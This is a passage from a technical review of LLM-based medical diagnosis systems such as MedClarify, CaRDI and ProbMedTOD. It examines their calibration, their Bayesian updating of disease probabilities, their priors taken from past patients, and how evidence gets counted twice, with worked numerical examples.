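Li and colleagues also measured how closely simulated patients keep to the case file. When they instructed GPT-3.5 to answer truthfully from the file, the file supported only 62.8% of its statements. When they had it select from a list of facts instead, this rose to 89.1%. MedClarify's simulated patient relies on instructions, and Wong and colleagues report no similar check. A newer model would probably do better than GPT-3.5, but any false answers would mislead both questioning systems.

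The judge's decisions can also be debatable. In one published example, the true diagnosis was cryoglobulinemic vasculitis, an inflammation of blood vessels caused by proteins that clump together in the cold. The judge marked MedClarify's answer, cryoglobulinemia, as correct, although this is only the name of the protein disorder. It marked the baseline's answer, leukocytoclastic vasculitis, as incorrect, although this is a type of blood-vessel inflammation.

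### The lower calibration error

The plain multi-turn baseline had an ECE of 0.371, and MedClarify's was 0.156, which is 0.215 lower. Wong and colleagues report one ECE for each system, without a confidence interval or separate results for each dataset.

An average gap of 16 percentage points is still considerable. For instance, a diagnosis given a 60% probability might be right 44% of the time. This gap is about half the best ECE in the MedEVM study, 31.3%, but the two studies used different cases and obtained probabilities differently.

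Higher accuracy explains only a small part of the drop in ECE. MedClarify was right about 6 percentage points more often than the baseline. If the baseline was overconfident throughout, that gain alone would have lowered its ECE by about 0.06. The other 0.15 or so has to come from different confidence scores.

A low ECE also doesn't show that the scores separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the Brier score is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies, which makes it a stricter test than ECE. Wong and colleagues provide a calibration plot but no Brier score.

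### Entropy can fall without new evidence

A worked example in one of the MedClarify paper's figures shows the likelihood, which the text doesn't define. A 17-year-old girl has had abdominal pain for 18 hours. Before she is asked a question, the model's scores are 0.8 for menstrual cramps, 0.4 for a urinary tract infection, 0.3 for appendicitis, 0.2 for cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and 0.1 for pancreatitis. After she confirms that the pain is cramping and in her lower abdomen, the model writes new scores, and ectopic pregnancy replaces pancreatitis on the list.

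MedClarify multiplies each new score by the old one, so the new score serves as the likelihood. Ectopic pregnancy has no old score, so it gets the average of the five old scores, 0.36. The table shows each step.

| Step | Cramps | Urinary infection | Appendicitis | Cholecystitis | Ectopic pregnancy | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scores | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
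| New scores divided by their total | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| After multiplying by the old scores | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.66 |
| After scaling with T = 1.1 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.77 |

The last row matches the probabilities in the figure, so the earlier calculations that used fresh scores as the likelihood use the same arithmetic as MedClarify. The prior in the example comes from the model's own earlier scores, although an overview diagram in the paper labels it "disease prevalence".

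If the patient's answer had changed nothing and the model had written the new scores on both turns, the entropy would still have fallen from 2.15 to 1.75 bits. Multiplying a list by itself squares every probability, which is the same as temperature scaling with T = 0.5. Scaling the result with T = 1.1 makes the overall temperature 0.55, so the two steps together sharpen the list.

Wong and colleagues measured how far entropy fell from 2.32 bits, its value when five diseases are equally likely. Over ten turns, the average entropy for both systems lay between about 1.6 and 2.2 bits, with average reductions of about 0.1 to 0.6 bits, and MedClarify's fell further. In the example with repeated scores, entropy would fall by 0.18 bits in a system that only normalises the scores and by 0.57 bits under MedClarify's rule. Repetition alone could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one Wong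 and colleagues found, but one example isn't enough to tell how much of the real gap came from repetition.

The fall in entropy is small for a system that carries all its evidence forward. If the model gave the example's new scores on every turn, starting from equal probabilities, MedClarify would stop after six turns with an entropy below 0.5 bits. The average entropies were much higher, perhaps because the scores were often nearly equal or conflicted between turns, or because the averages leave out consultations that had already ended. Or MedClarify may multiply only the two latest lists of scores. The worked example is consistent with this because its prior is a list of raw scores, but the prior would also be raw scores if the example showed the first update of a consultation.

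ECE is more informative than entropy because it takes the true diagnoses into account, so sharpening an overconfident list without justification worsens ECE. Entropy is also a poor substitute for accuracy in other systems. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing the first question, accuracy changed by 3 percentage points, while average entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.001. Saley and colleagues found that choosing each question for its immediate information gain did worse than their full method in six of eight comparisons.

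### Accuracy and the number of questions

The next table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama-3.3-70B's leading diagnosis was correct. The last column is the unweighted average of the percentages for the three datasets.

| System | NEJM | MediQ | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, details hidden | 8.7 | 26.0 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Plain multi-turn baseline | 28.0 | 41.2 | 44.3 | 37.8 |
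| MedClarify | 36.1 | 46.1 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| One answer, full case | 36.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 45.7 |

MedClarify scored 26.9 points higher than the single answer on incomplete cases, the improvement that Wong and colleagues feature in their abstract. The plain baseline gained 21.2 of those points just by asking questions, so MedClarify's additions to ordinary questioning together contributed the remaining 5.7.

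On each dataset, the 95% intervals for MedClarify and the baseline don't overlap, but these intervals only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same cases. They don't include the uncertainty from testing a limited number of patients. With 170 cases, an accuracy of 48.4% has a sampling margin of about 7.5 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between the two systems can be smaller because both diagnosed the same patients, but Wong and colleagues don't report it.

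Another experiment hid one type of information at a time in the NEJM cases. MedClarify's lead over the baseline was largest when imaging results were missing. It got 57.6% of those 66 cases right, compared with 34.8% for the baseline, a difference of 15 cases. When social history was missing, the baseline was ahead by one case out of 32.

The gains were less consistent with other language models. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the baseline first and MedClarify second.

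| Model and dataset | Up to ten questions | Up to five questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, NEJM | 32.9 → 34.7 | 24.7 → 24.1 |
| GPT-5.1, MediQ | 48.1 → 50.4 | 46.5 → 38.0 |
| GPT-5.1, MedQA | 44.1 → 45.3 | 37.1 → 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, NEJM | 31.2 → 33.5 | 27.2 → 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MediQ | 33.3 → 41.1 | 28.7 → 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 37.1 → 41.8 | 27.7 → 32.4 |
| Llama-3.3, NEJM | 28.0 → 36.1 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
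| Llama-3.3, MediQ | 41.2 → 46.1 | 37.2 → 39.5 |
| Llama-3.3, MedQA | 44.3 → 48.4 | 38.2 → 34.1 |

With ten questions, MedClarify led in all nine comparisons, but for GPT-5.1 its three leads total only eight more correct diagnoses out of 469. When the limit was five questions, the baseline led in four of the nine comparisons, once by 8.5 points, although Wong and colleagues describe the findings at that limit as consistent.

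With Llama, MedClarify asked an average of 8.96 questions per case, compared with 9.81 for the baseline. These averages count every question asked before the system stops, whether its diagnosis is right or wrong, although Wong and colleagues present them as the number of questions needed to reach the correct diagnosis. A system that becomes confident sooner will ask fewer questions even if its confidence is unjustified. The averages and standard deviations imply that at least half of MedClarify's consultations and more than 90% of the baseline's reached the ten-question limit.

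### What could have lowered the ECE

Wong and colleagues write that the systems they compare differ only in how they select questions. Elsewhere, however, they credit Bayesian updating, which the baseline doesn't use, for MedClarify's faster fall in entropy. MedClarify also applies temperature scaling. Any improvement in its calibration therefore has at least three possible causes: Bayesian updating, temperature scaling, and better questions, which could bring in evidence that justifies the model's confidence.

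In the worked example, the figure contrasts MedClarify's probability of 0.59 for menstrual cramps with a "naive" probability of 0.80. MedClarify's number is lower mainly because of normalisation. The 0.80 is a raw score from a list that adds up to 2.0, so normalising it gives 0.40. The Bayesian update then raises the probability to 0.63, and temperature scaling lowers it to 0.59.

Two other results suggest that the baseline's ECE also comes from raw scores. First, some baseline consultations ended before the tenth question. A raw score of 1.0 would pass MedClarify's stopping tests, but a single normalised list could not have. Second, the baseline had an ECE of 0.37 and an accuracy of 38%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.75, which is above the ceiling of 0.714 for normalised scores.

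If so, dividing the baseline's scores by their total might have removed much of the error without Bayesian updating or temperature scaling. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) treats this division as a calibration method. The method has a model rate its answer and several plausible alternatives separately, then divides the answer's confidence by the total if the total is above 1.

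An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged, could separate these causes. Wong and colleagues describe a version of MedClarify that selects questions by information gain alone, without the terms for disease classification and spread. But this version also skips the Bayesian update and takes its probabilities directly from the model, so it changes two things at once. The paper's figures and tables contain no separate results for this version. A further analysis found that varying the weights of the three terms had little effect on performance, but it did not measure the effect of the update or T.

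MedClarify reports no experiment that removes the Bayesian update or changes the temperature while keeping everything else the same, so the drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.16 can't be attributed to either one.

### Confidence for use in a clinic

On these simulated cases, MedClarify's confidence scores were closer to its accuracy than the baseline's scores were to the baseline's accuracy. Wong and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they call MedClarify's scores clinically meaningful and suggest that the scores could inform decisions in practice.

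The simulated patients give clear answers, while real patients may be unsure, contradict themselves or mention something irrelevant. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications may make the system look better than it would be in a clinic. The simplifications matter for calibration as well as accuracy, because an ambiguous answer could lead the model to write overly decisive scores, which the next multiplication would strengthen.

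The simulated patient can also report things that a real one usually couldn't. In the cryoglobulinemia example, MedClarify asks for the result of a cold agglutinin test, which looks for antibodies that make red blood cells clump. A doctor might find that result in the records or have to order the test and wait. Exam questions and quiz cases have a different mix of diseases from an ordinary clinic, so if diagnoses with a given score were right 60% of the time in this test, they might be right more or less often in a clinic.

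### A test of the update and the temperature

To separate the causes, a developer could record the questions, answers and raw scores from every turn of each consultation, then recalculate the final probabilities without new calls to the language model. The recalculation would run with and without the Bayesian update, setting T to 1, 1.1 or a value fitted to other cases. These six versions would normalise the scores, and a seventh would leave them raw to match the apparent baseline. All seven would use the same evidence and stop at the same turn.

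Comparing the raw scores with the normalised scores at T = 1 would show the effect of normalisation. Adding the update at the same T would show the effect of multiplying by earlier scores, and raising T from 1 to 1.1 would show the effect of MedClarify's temperature. Because the update sharpens the list, it may score better or worse simply by changing overall confidence. Fitting T separately for each version largely removes that difference. If the version with the update still had a lower Brier score or log loss than the version without it, the earlier rankings would be adding useful information about which disease is correct.

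All five runs of a case have to go in the same set, either the one for fitting T or the one for testing. Otherwise, the test would include patients that had already influenced T. It would also make sense to replay consultations from both MedClarify and the plain baseline, because the update might work well only with one system's questions.

Other studies have used parts of this design. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) divides the same case into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns without changing the content or its order. *CLIMB* (2026) uses one separate probability model to measure how much information two systems' questions obtained, so neither system's own confidence affects the comparison. *ALFA* (2025) changes the model that writes the questions and keeps the components that decide when to stop and what to diagnose fixed, which is the reverse of what MedClarify needs.

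Replaying consultations can't measure how the Bayesian update affects which questions MedClarify asks. The system writes its questions to challenge the leading disease, so an update that changes the leading disease also changes the next question. Measuring this effect requires new consultations with and without the update, using the same question-selection rule and the same number of questions.

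## CaRDI: using disease frequencies from past patients

CaRDI, which Zhou and colleagues released in August 2026, takes both its prior and its likelihoods from smoothed counts across 100,000 training cases, whereas MedClarify takes its prior from its own earlier ranking. In CaRDI, the language model has a small effect on the starting probabilities and none on the later updates.

### From counts to a starting distribution

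With add-one smoothing, the simplest kind, the likelihood of an answer is

P(answer | d) = (patients with d who gave this answer + 1) / (patients with d + number of possible answers)

Suppose 25 of the clinic's 50 patients with cellulitis had a fever. Fever has two possible answers, so the estimate is 26/52, or 50%. If none of the clinic's 30 patients with a ruptured cyst had a rash, the estimate for a rash is 1/32, about 3%, instead of zero.

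Each test consultation opens with the patient's age, sex and one positive finding. CaRDI applies Bayes' rule to these facts using the counts, which gives a distribution over the possible diseases. The language model scores the disease names from the same facts, which gives a second distribution. CaRDI combines the two with a weighted geometric average:

b₀(d) = P_counts(d)^(1−η) × P_model(d)^η / Z

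Here η is the weight on the model, between 0 and 1, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After each answer, CaRDI updates this distribution by Bayes' rule, using the counted likelihoods.

A geometric average suits this design because, unlike an ordinary average, it gives the same result whether it is taken before or after updating. If both distributions were multiplied by the same likelihood first, the average would contain that likelihood raised to the powers 1 − η and η, which add up to 1, so the likelihood would still be counted exactly once.

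Zhou and colleagues set η to 0.02. Raising the model's probabilities to the power 0.02 and renormalising is temperature scaling with T = 1/0.02 = 50. The counts are raised to the power 0.98, which is a temperature of 1.02, so they hardly change. The table combines the clinic's frequencies for a swollen calf with the model's list.

| Weight on the model (η) | DVT | Cellulitis | Ruptured cyst |
|---|---|---|---|
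| 0 (counts alone) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 (CaRDI) | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 1 (model alone) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The model's 80% estimate for DVT raises the combined probability by one percentage point. Even if the model rated one disease a million times as likely as another, the odds between them would change by only 32%. The effect is even weaker in practice because CaRDI averages the log-probabilities of each name's tokens, making the total temperature 200 for a four-token name.

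### Accuracy with three language models

Zhou and colleagues tested CaRDI on 490 DDXPlus cases covering 49 possible diseases, with a limit of ten questions. The strongest competitor was their own adaptation of BED-LLM, Choudhury and colleagues' method of choosing questions by information gain. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the leading diagnosis was correct.

| Language model | No questions | BED-LLM | CaRDI | Questions CaRDI asked |
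|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.86 | 87.35 | 96.12 | 3.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.86 | 87.35 | 96.69 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.06 | 87.35 | 96.37 | 3.58 |

CaRDI's lead of about nine points is well outside sampling error. With Llama, the 95% interval runs from 6.3 to 11.8 points.

Changing the language model made almost no difference. CaRDI's best and worst results are less than three patients apart, and BED-LLM diagnosed 428 patients correctly with all three models. CaRDI's results had little room to vary because it gives the model a weight of 0.02 and gets nearly all of its diagnostic information from the training counts. The identical BED-LLM scores suggest that the adapted version also depends little on the language model.

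CaRDI's method of choosing questions doesn't explain its accuracy either. It picks questions by their expected effect on a measure of clinical harm, which penalises wrong diagnoses and missed alternatives. When Zhou and colleagues replaced that measure with entropy and kept the same counts, accuracy was 96.55%, compared with 96.37% for the full system. The harm measure did reduce the number of severe diseases missing from the final list.

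On the MediQ benchmark, CaRDI has no table of counts, and the language model rescores four answer options after every reply. CaRDI was right in 66.9% of cases, compared with 63.5% for the best competing method that also asked questions. This lead is smaller than the one on DDXPlus. Although the tasks differ, that is consistent with counts producing most of the advantage on DDXPlus.

### How DDXPlus makes its patients

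DDXPlus favours a system that learns from counts. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) generated its synthetic patients from a medical knowledge base and, with some exceptions, drew each finding independently of the others, given the patient's disease, age and sex. CaRDI's update also assumes that findings are independent within a disease, so it closely matches how the patients were generated. In real patients, findings often occur together, which breaks this assumption.

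The training set is also large enough to estimate the generator's probabilities closely. With 100,000 cases and 49 diseases, the average disease has about 2,000 cases, and a finding present in half of them has a sampling error of about two percentage points. The priors fit the test cases too, because Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave the training and test sets the same mix of diseases.

That mix doesn't match a real clinic's. The generator limited each disease's rate to between 10% and 100%, which makes very rare diseases more common than they should be. Fansi Tchango and colleagues also discarded any patient whose disease a rule-based diagnostic system had missed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. One of their baselines, which used no language model, reached 99.21% accuracy. CaRDI's 96% therefore shows that counts work very well when future patients come from the same generator,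 but it is much weaker evidence about hospital patients.

CaRDI also gets its answers directly from the patient's record. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that uses DDXPlus counts but gets answers through conversation. A language model phrases each question and converts the simulated patient's reply into a value such as "yes" or "no", and a separate program does the Bayesian calculation. With GPT-5.4-nano as the language model, the system diagnosed 82% and 81% of patients correctly in two tests of 100 patients.

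In conversation, accuracy depended heavily on the language model. It ranged from 56% to 78% across six models on the same 50 patients, although every version used the same counts. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 cases in which the system committed to a wrong diagnosis. In 41 of them, the program had recorded several findings during the conversation that the patient didn't have. In 16, the counts couldn't clearly separate the leading diseases even with every true finding supplied.

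### The conformal correction

CaRDI has to estimate the harm it would cause by stopping now. The actual harm is measured as a loss, L, from 0 to 1. Half of L depends on whether the leading diagnosis is wrong, and half on how much of the reference differential is missing from CaRDI's list, with severe diseases counting double. Nobody knows L during a consultation, so CaRDI estimates it as R, using its own disease probabilities. If those probabilities are overconfident, R is too low.

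Conformal calibration adds a safety margin based on past errors. Zhou and colleagues calculated L − R at each turn for 441 held-out cases, sorted the differences and took the 398th smallest, so that about 90% of them were no larger. If this value, q, is positive, CaRDI adds it to the estimate:

U = min(1, R + max(0, q))

For example, an estimated loss of 0.10 and a margin of 0.15 give an upper estimate U of 0.25. If new cases resemble the held-out ones, the actual loss at any turn chosen in advance will be at or below U at least 90% of the time.

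With the correction, the share of cases in which the actual loss exceeded the estimate fell from 37.4% to 6.9%. A very large margin could achieve this trivially, since a loss can never exceed 1. But the margin was small enough to be useful, because CaRDI asked only 0.26 more questions per case and its average loss fell from 0.073 to 0.059.

The 90% guarantee doesn't strictly cover CaRDI's normal use, in which it selects its questions and decides when to stop. The guarantee applies to a fixed turn, and the held-out consultations used random questions. The 6.9% test result for normal use is encouraging. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so the margin could be too small for one disease and too large for another.

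Unlike temperature scaling, the conformal correction leaves the disease probabilities unchanged. If CaRDI gives DVT a probability of 90% when 70% would be right, the margin makes CaRDI less likely to stop, but the list still shows 90%. Zhou and colleagues report no ECE or Brier score for the disease probabilities, so we don't know how well calibrated the probabilities are.

### ProbMedTOD: frequencies estimated by a language model

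Few clinics have 100,000 labelled cases. ProbMedTOD, which Saley and colleagues released in November 2026, builds its Bayesian network from 144 DDXPlus cases or 66 hospital notes on lung disease. These records determine only which symptoms and risk factors the network includes. The links to each disease come from medical reference pages, and Gemini 3.8 Flash estimates the probabilities. For a disease's baseline frequency, Gemini is prompted to estimate how many adults in a million currently have it, so the priors are a language model's estimates rather than counts of patients.

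During a consultation, a language model picks out the findings that the patient has confirmed or denied. The network then computes

P(d | findings) ∝ P(d | risk factors) × Πᵢ P(symptom answer i | d)

The network's probabilities carry over from turn to turn, while the language model handles the conversation. The model receives the network's list as advice when it chooses a question and when it makes the final diagnosis. The model can depart from that advice, whereas CaRDI always reports the disease with the highest calculated probability.

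The next table gives the percentage of correct leading diagnoses, first without the network and then with it.

| Language model | DDXPlus | Hospital lung notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37 → 47 | 36 → 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37 → 48 | 38 → 49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 → 53 | 46 → 48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70 → 67 | 63 → 64 |

Small models gained about ten points and large ones almost nothing. Saley and colleagues looked for the reason with the mean reciprocal rank, which scores a case 1 if the right disease comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. On DDXPlus, the network's final list included the right disease in 78% of Gemini's cases. Gemini's score rose by 0.05 in those cases and fell by 0.23 in the rest. A strong model has little to gain when the list includes the right disease, but it can still lose a lot when the list omits it.

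Saley and colleagues also built a network from one million DDXPlus cases and tested parts of it separately. Given only the network's vocabulary of findings, Qwen3-4B was right in 47% of cases, no better than with the automatically built network. Adding the links between findings and diseases helped most, raising accuracy to 59%. Adding the counted probabilities, which show how often each finding occurs with each disease, raised it to 62%.

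The two networks' priors also describe different populations. The language model estimated frequencies among all adults, including healthy ones, while the DDXPlus counts describe people who are already ill. A clinic that uses priors for all adults will overestimate how common a disease is among its patients if that disease rarely sends people to a doctor.

### Correcting for a new population

If only the disease frequencies differ, the correction is simple. A posterior is proportional to P(findings | d) × P_old(d). Dividing it by the old frequency leaves the likelihood, and multiplying by the new frequency gives the posterior for the new population:

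P_new(d | findings) = P_old(d | findings) × r(d) / Σₖ P_old(k | findings) × r(k)

where r(d) = P_new(d) / P_old(d). *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability adjustment. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains, it works with a fixed classifier, so nobody has to retrain the model. A common reference for the method, listed in *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023), is a 2002 paper by Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker.

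In the D-dimer study, for example, 19% of patients had DVT, and a positive test raised the probability to 35%. Suppose that only 5% of patients with suspected DVT at another practice have it. The ratio of the new frequency to the study's is 0.05 / 0.188 = 0.27 for DVT and 0.95 / 0.812 = 1.17 for no DVT. Multiplying the study's probabilities after a positive test by these ratios gives 0.094 and 0.758. Renormalising gives an 11% probability of DVT after a positive test, compared with 35% in the study.

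This holds only if patients with a given disease have the same findings in both places. If the second practice sees people earlier, when their clots are smaller, fewer of them may test positive, and the likelihoods need to change too. The appendix to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the same formula but mistakenly states that the posteriors stay the same in the two populations. The formula instead requires the likelihoods to stay the same, since unchanged posteriors would need no correction.

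The old posteriors must also be calibrated. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports that correcting class frequencies alone wasn't enough for an image classifier, because its probabilities were miscalibrated even when the frequencies matched. When a system needs both corrections, temperature scaling should come first, with a T fitted to the old population. If it came second, it would also shrink the frequency correction, so that at T = 2 a fourfold change in the odds would become twofold.

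### A language model's unknown frequencies

The correction needs the old frequencies, which nobody knows for a language model. Its training text includes case reports, textbooks and patient forums, and the model has no table of disease frequencies to look up. The next table applies the correction to the model's list for the swollen calf (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), using the clinic's frequencies of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Each row assumes different old frequencies for the model.

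| Assumed implicit frequencies | DVT | Cellulitis | Ruptured cyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the clinic's | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Equal for all three | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The last assumption puts cellulitis first, and nothing in the model's list shows which row is right.

Evidence suggests that a model's implicit frequencies may not match a real population. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared 28,800 simulated mental health responses from four models with American health survey data and found that they matched no real population. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that the models it tested made psychiatric patients female almost every time, although depression and generalised anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men.

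Asking a model for its disease frequencies may not help. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the numbers a model writes can differ from those implied by its choices. A clinic with enough labelled cases can instead fit a scaling factor and a separate shift to each disease's log-probability. The shifts correct for the difference between the model's frequencies and the clinic's, so the clinic doesn't need to know the model's.

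### Using the prior once

Over several turns, Bayes' rule gives

P(d | all answers) ∝ P(d) × P(answer 1 | d) × P(answer 2 | d) × …

with each likelihood taking account of the earlier answers if the findings are related. The disease frequency P(d) appears once, however many questions the patient answers. A program can easily break this rule if it multiplies by the clinic's frequencies at every turn and also carries the result forward.

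Suppose the program starts with the clinic's disease frequencies for the patient with the swollen calf, and she gives three answers that are equally likely under every disease. Her probabilities should stay at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, with an entropy of 1.49 bits. If the program multiplies by the frequencies again after each answer, the probabilities become 0.02, 0.87 and 0.11, and the entropy falls to 0.66 bits. A fever would lower the entropy by about the same amount, but her answers gave no evidence about which disease she has.

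Used correctly, the prior sets the starting probabilities, and after that only likelihoods that differ between diseases can change them. Past-patient frequencies therefore can't fix static entropy if the system asks uninformative questions or its likelihoods don't depend on the answers. The starting probabilities still affect how the entropy changes: a fever raises the entropy if the calculation starts from the model's list but lowers it if it starts from the clinic's frequencies.

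### Rare diseases and biased records

Priors counted from past patients can be far lower for a rare disease than for a common one. In the DDXPlus training records, Kesmen and colleagues found that the most common disease was about 200 times as frequent as the rarest. Three independent findings, each six times as common in the rarest disease as in the most common one, would be enough to offset that difference (6 × 6 × 6 = 216).

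Kesmen and colleagues also compared counted priors with equal ones on 50 patients. Overall accuracy was 70% with both. Equal priors raised accuracy on rare diseases from 62% to 77% and lowered it on moderately common ones from 76% to 65%, but each change was only two patients. Their system asks at least 12 questions before it gives a diagnosis, so the evidence can outweigh the prior. The choice of prior would probably matter more in a shorter consultation.

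Likelihoods are also less reliable for rare diseases. Suppose the records contain 20 patients with a rare disease and 20,000 with a common one, and none of them had a certain rash. Add-one smoothing estimates the rash's probability as 1/22 for the rare disease and 1/20,002 for the common one. The rash would then appear to favor the rare disease by a factor of about 900, just because the records contain so few cases of it. That factor almost cancels the thousandfold difference in the priors.

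CaRDI offers some protection against overlooking dangerous alternative diagnoses by using a second set of probabilities, learned from the full reference differentials in the training data, to decide which diseases stay on the list. This makes the list long, averaging 15 of the 49 diseases, and in 30% of cases it still omitted at least one severe disease that was in the reference differential.

Counts from real records also reproduce past mistakes. If doctors at a clinic miss half of all DVT cases, its records will show only half the true number, and a system that uses them will start with too low a prior. Missing entries can also distort the likelihoods. MoBayes treats most findings absent from a DDXPlus record as a "no", which is reasonable for synthetic patients with complete records. In a hospital, a missing entry may mean that nobody asked. If half of patients with cellulitis have a fever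 but doctors record it for only 60% of those, the rate estimated from the records will be 30%.

Even accurate counts go out of date. Suppose influenza accounts for 2% of a clinic's patients in summer and 20% in winter, and with the summer prior, a patient's findings give a 10% probability of influenza. Using the winter frequency instead raises that to 58%. If a new strain also causes different symptoms, the clinic needs new likelihoods as well.

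## Counting the same evidence twice, and how tempering limits it

CaRDI multiplies the likelihoods of a patient's findings as if they were unrelated within each disease, so when findings overlap, it counts some of the evidence more than once. MedClarify can also overcount evidence, because its model processes the whole case again on every turn and the system multiplies the new scores by earlier ones that already reflect most of that case. A tempered update reduces the overcounting, but its side effects depend on whether the power applies to the new evidence alone or to the whole list.

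### Findings that share a cause

Suppose the skin over the patient's swollen calf is both warm and red. Each sign is three times as common in cellulitis as in DVT, but the same inflammation causes both. Leaving the cyst aside, the odds of cellulitis against DVT from the model's list are 0.15 to 0.80, or 0.19. The warmth raises them to 0.56, a probability of 36%. If everyone with warm skin also has red skin, the redness adds no information and the probability should stay at 36%. Treating the redness as separate evidence would raise the odds to 1.69, a probability of 63%, and wrongly make cellulitis the more likely diagnosis.

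The exact remedy is to estimate, for each disease, how common redness is among patients with warm skin. *Sequential Bayesian inference with correlated heavy-ion datasets* (2026), a physics paper, uses a small model to compare updates that assume independence with updates that account for the earlier data. The first kind moved further from the correct answer as the correlation grew, while the second reproduced it exactly. A clinic would struggle to account for earlier findings in this way from its records, since ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 possible combinations for each disease.

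A cheaper remedy is to shrink the total. If k findings are equally strong and their errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent findings. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take this formula from earlier work on normally distributed errors. With ρ = 0.5, the warmth and the redness are worth 1.33 findings instead of 2, so each likelihood ratio gets an exponent of 0.67. Cellulitis then has a probability of 45%.

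Shao and colleagues also worked out the exact answer for a yes-or-no case. Two sources each give three reports about a hidden fact, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between reports from the same source varies from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies). The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports are worth, and how many Claude Haiku 5.5 in effect counted them as. The last two columns give the average squared distance from the correct probability for two simple rules.

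| Correlation | Exact worth | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Error, counting every report | Error, counting one per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.030 | 0 |

Counting each source once is therefore right only for copies. At a correlation of 0.3, it is worse than counting everything. Shao and colleagues found the same trade-off when they put the rule into a prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already weighted the reports almost perfectly, and with independent reports the rule raised their error from about zero to 0.044. It made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate with independent reports and more accurate with copies. The prompts stated the correlation, which nobody knows for a patient's symptoms, so the near-perfect results are weak evidence of how well these models would weigh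 real findings.

### Fresh scores for the whole case

Overcounting through fresh scores doesn't need correlated findings, or even a bad model. Suppose the model's list after each answer is exactly right given everything so far. If P is the prior, L₀ the likelihood of the opening complaint and Lₜ the likelihood of answer t, the list after answer t is

sₜ(d) ∝ P(d) × L₀(d) × L₁(d) × … × Lₜ(d)

A system that starts from equal probabilities and multiplies the lists from n turns gets

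s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ ∝ Pⁿ × L₀ⁿ × L₁ⁿ × L₂ⁿ⁻¹ × … × Lₙ

The opening complaint and the prior are both counted again at every turn, so after ten turns each has been counted ten times, while the latest answer has been counted once.

Suppose the patient with the swollen calf gives three uninformative answers, and the model correctly writes 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 each time. Multiplying these distributions puts DVT at 99%. She then reports a fever, and the model correctly writes 0.51, 0.48 and 0.02. Multiplying by this distribution leaves DVT at 99%, and tempering with T = 1.1 after every turn only lowers that to 98%. An update meant to fix static entropy can therefore cause it, because the false certainty it builds up leaves an informative answer with almost no effect.

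Uninformative answers make the double counting worse. In Wong and colleagues' description of MedClarify, the model that adds answers to the case leaves out replies such as "I am not sure". The diagnosing model then scores an unchanged description, and if the update still runs, it multiplies in the same evidence again. The worked example doesn't rule out that MedClarify combines only the two latest lists, in which case the complaint would count twice rather than ten times.

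One proposed repair is to divide a model's probabilities by the starting prior, which converts them into a likelihood ratio. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) do this in *Position*, where they argue that programs coordinating several language models should keep their own Bayesian beliefs. The division works if the model judged only the new message. If the model read the whole case, the division removes the extra copies of P but leaves every copy of L₀.

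Dividing each list by the one before it isolates the effect of the new answer, since sₜ / sₜ₋₁ is proportional to Lₜ. But multiplying the opening list by all of these ratios just gives back the latest list. So if the fresh scores are sound, the correct Bayesian update adds nothing to them. It adds information only when the likelihood comes from a separate judgment about the new answer.

### BayesPath: one slide, up to 26 views

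*BayesPath* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with repeated evidence directly. It is by a different team from MedClarify's, though both lead authors are called Wong. The system diagnoses tissue from microscope slides. Because the digital images can be 100,000 pixels across, it examines each slide one region at a time.

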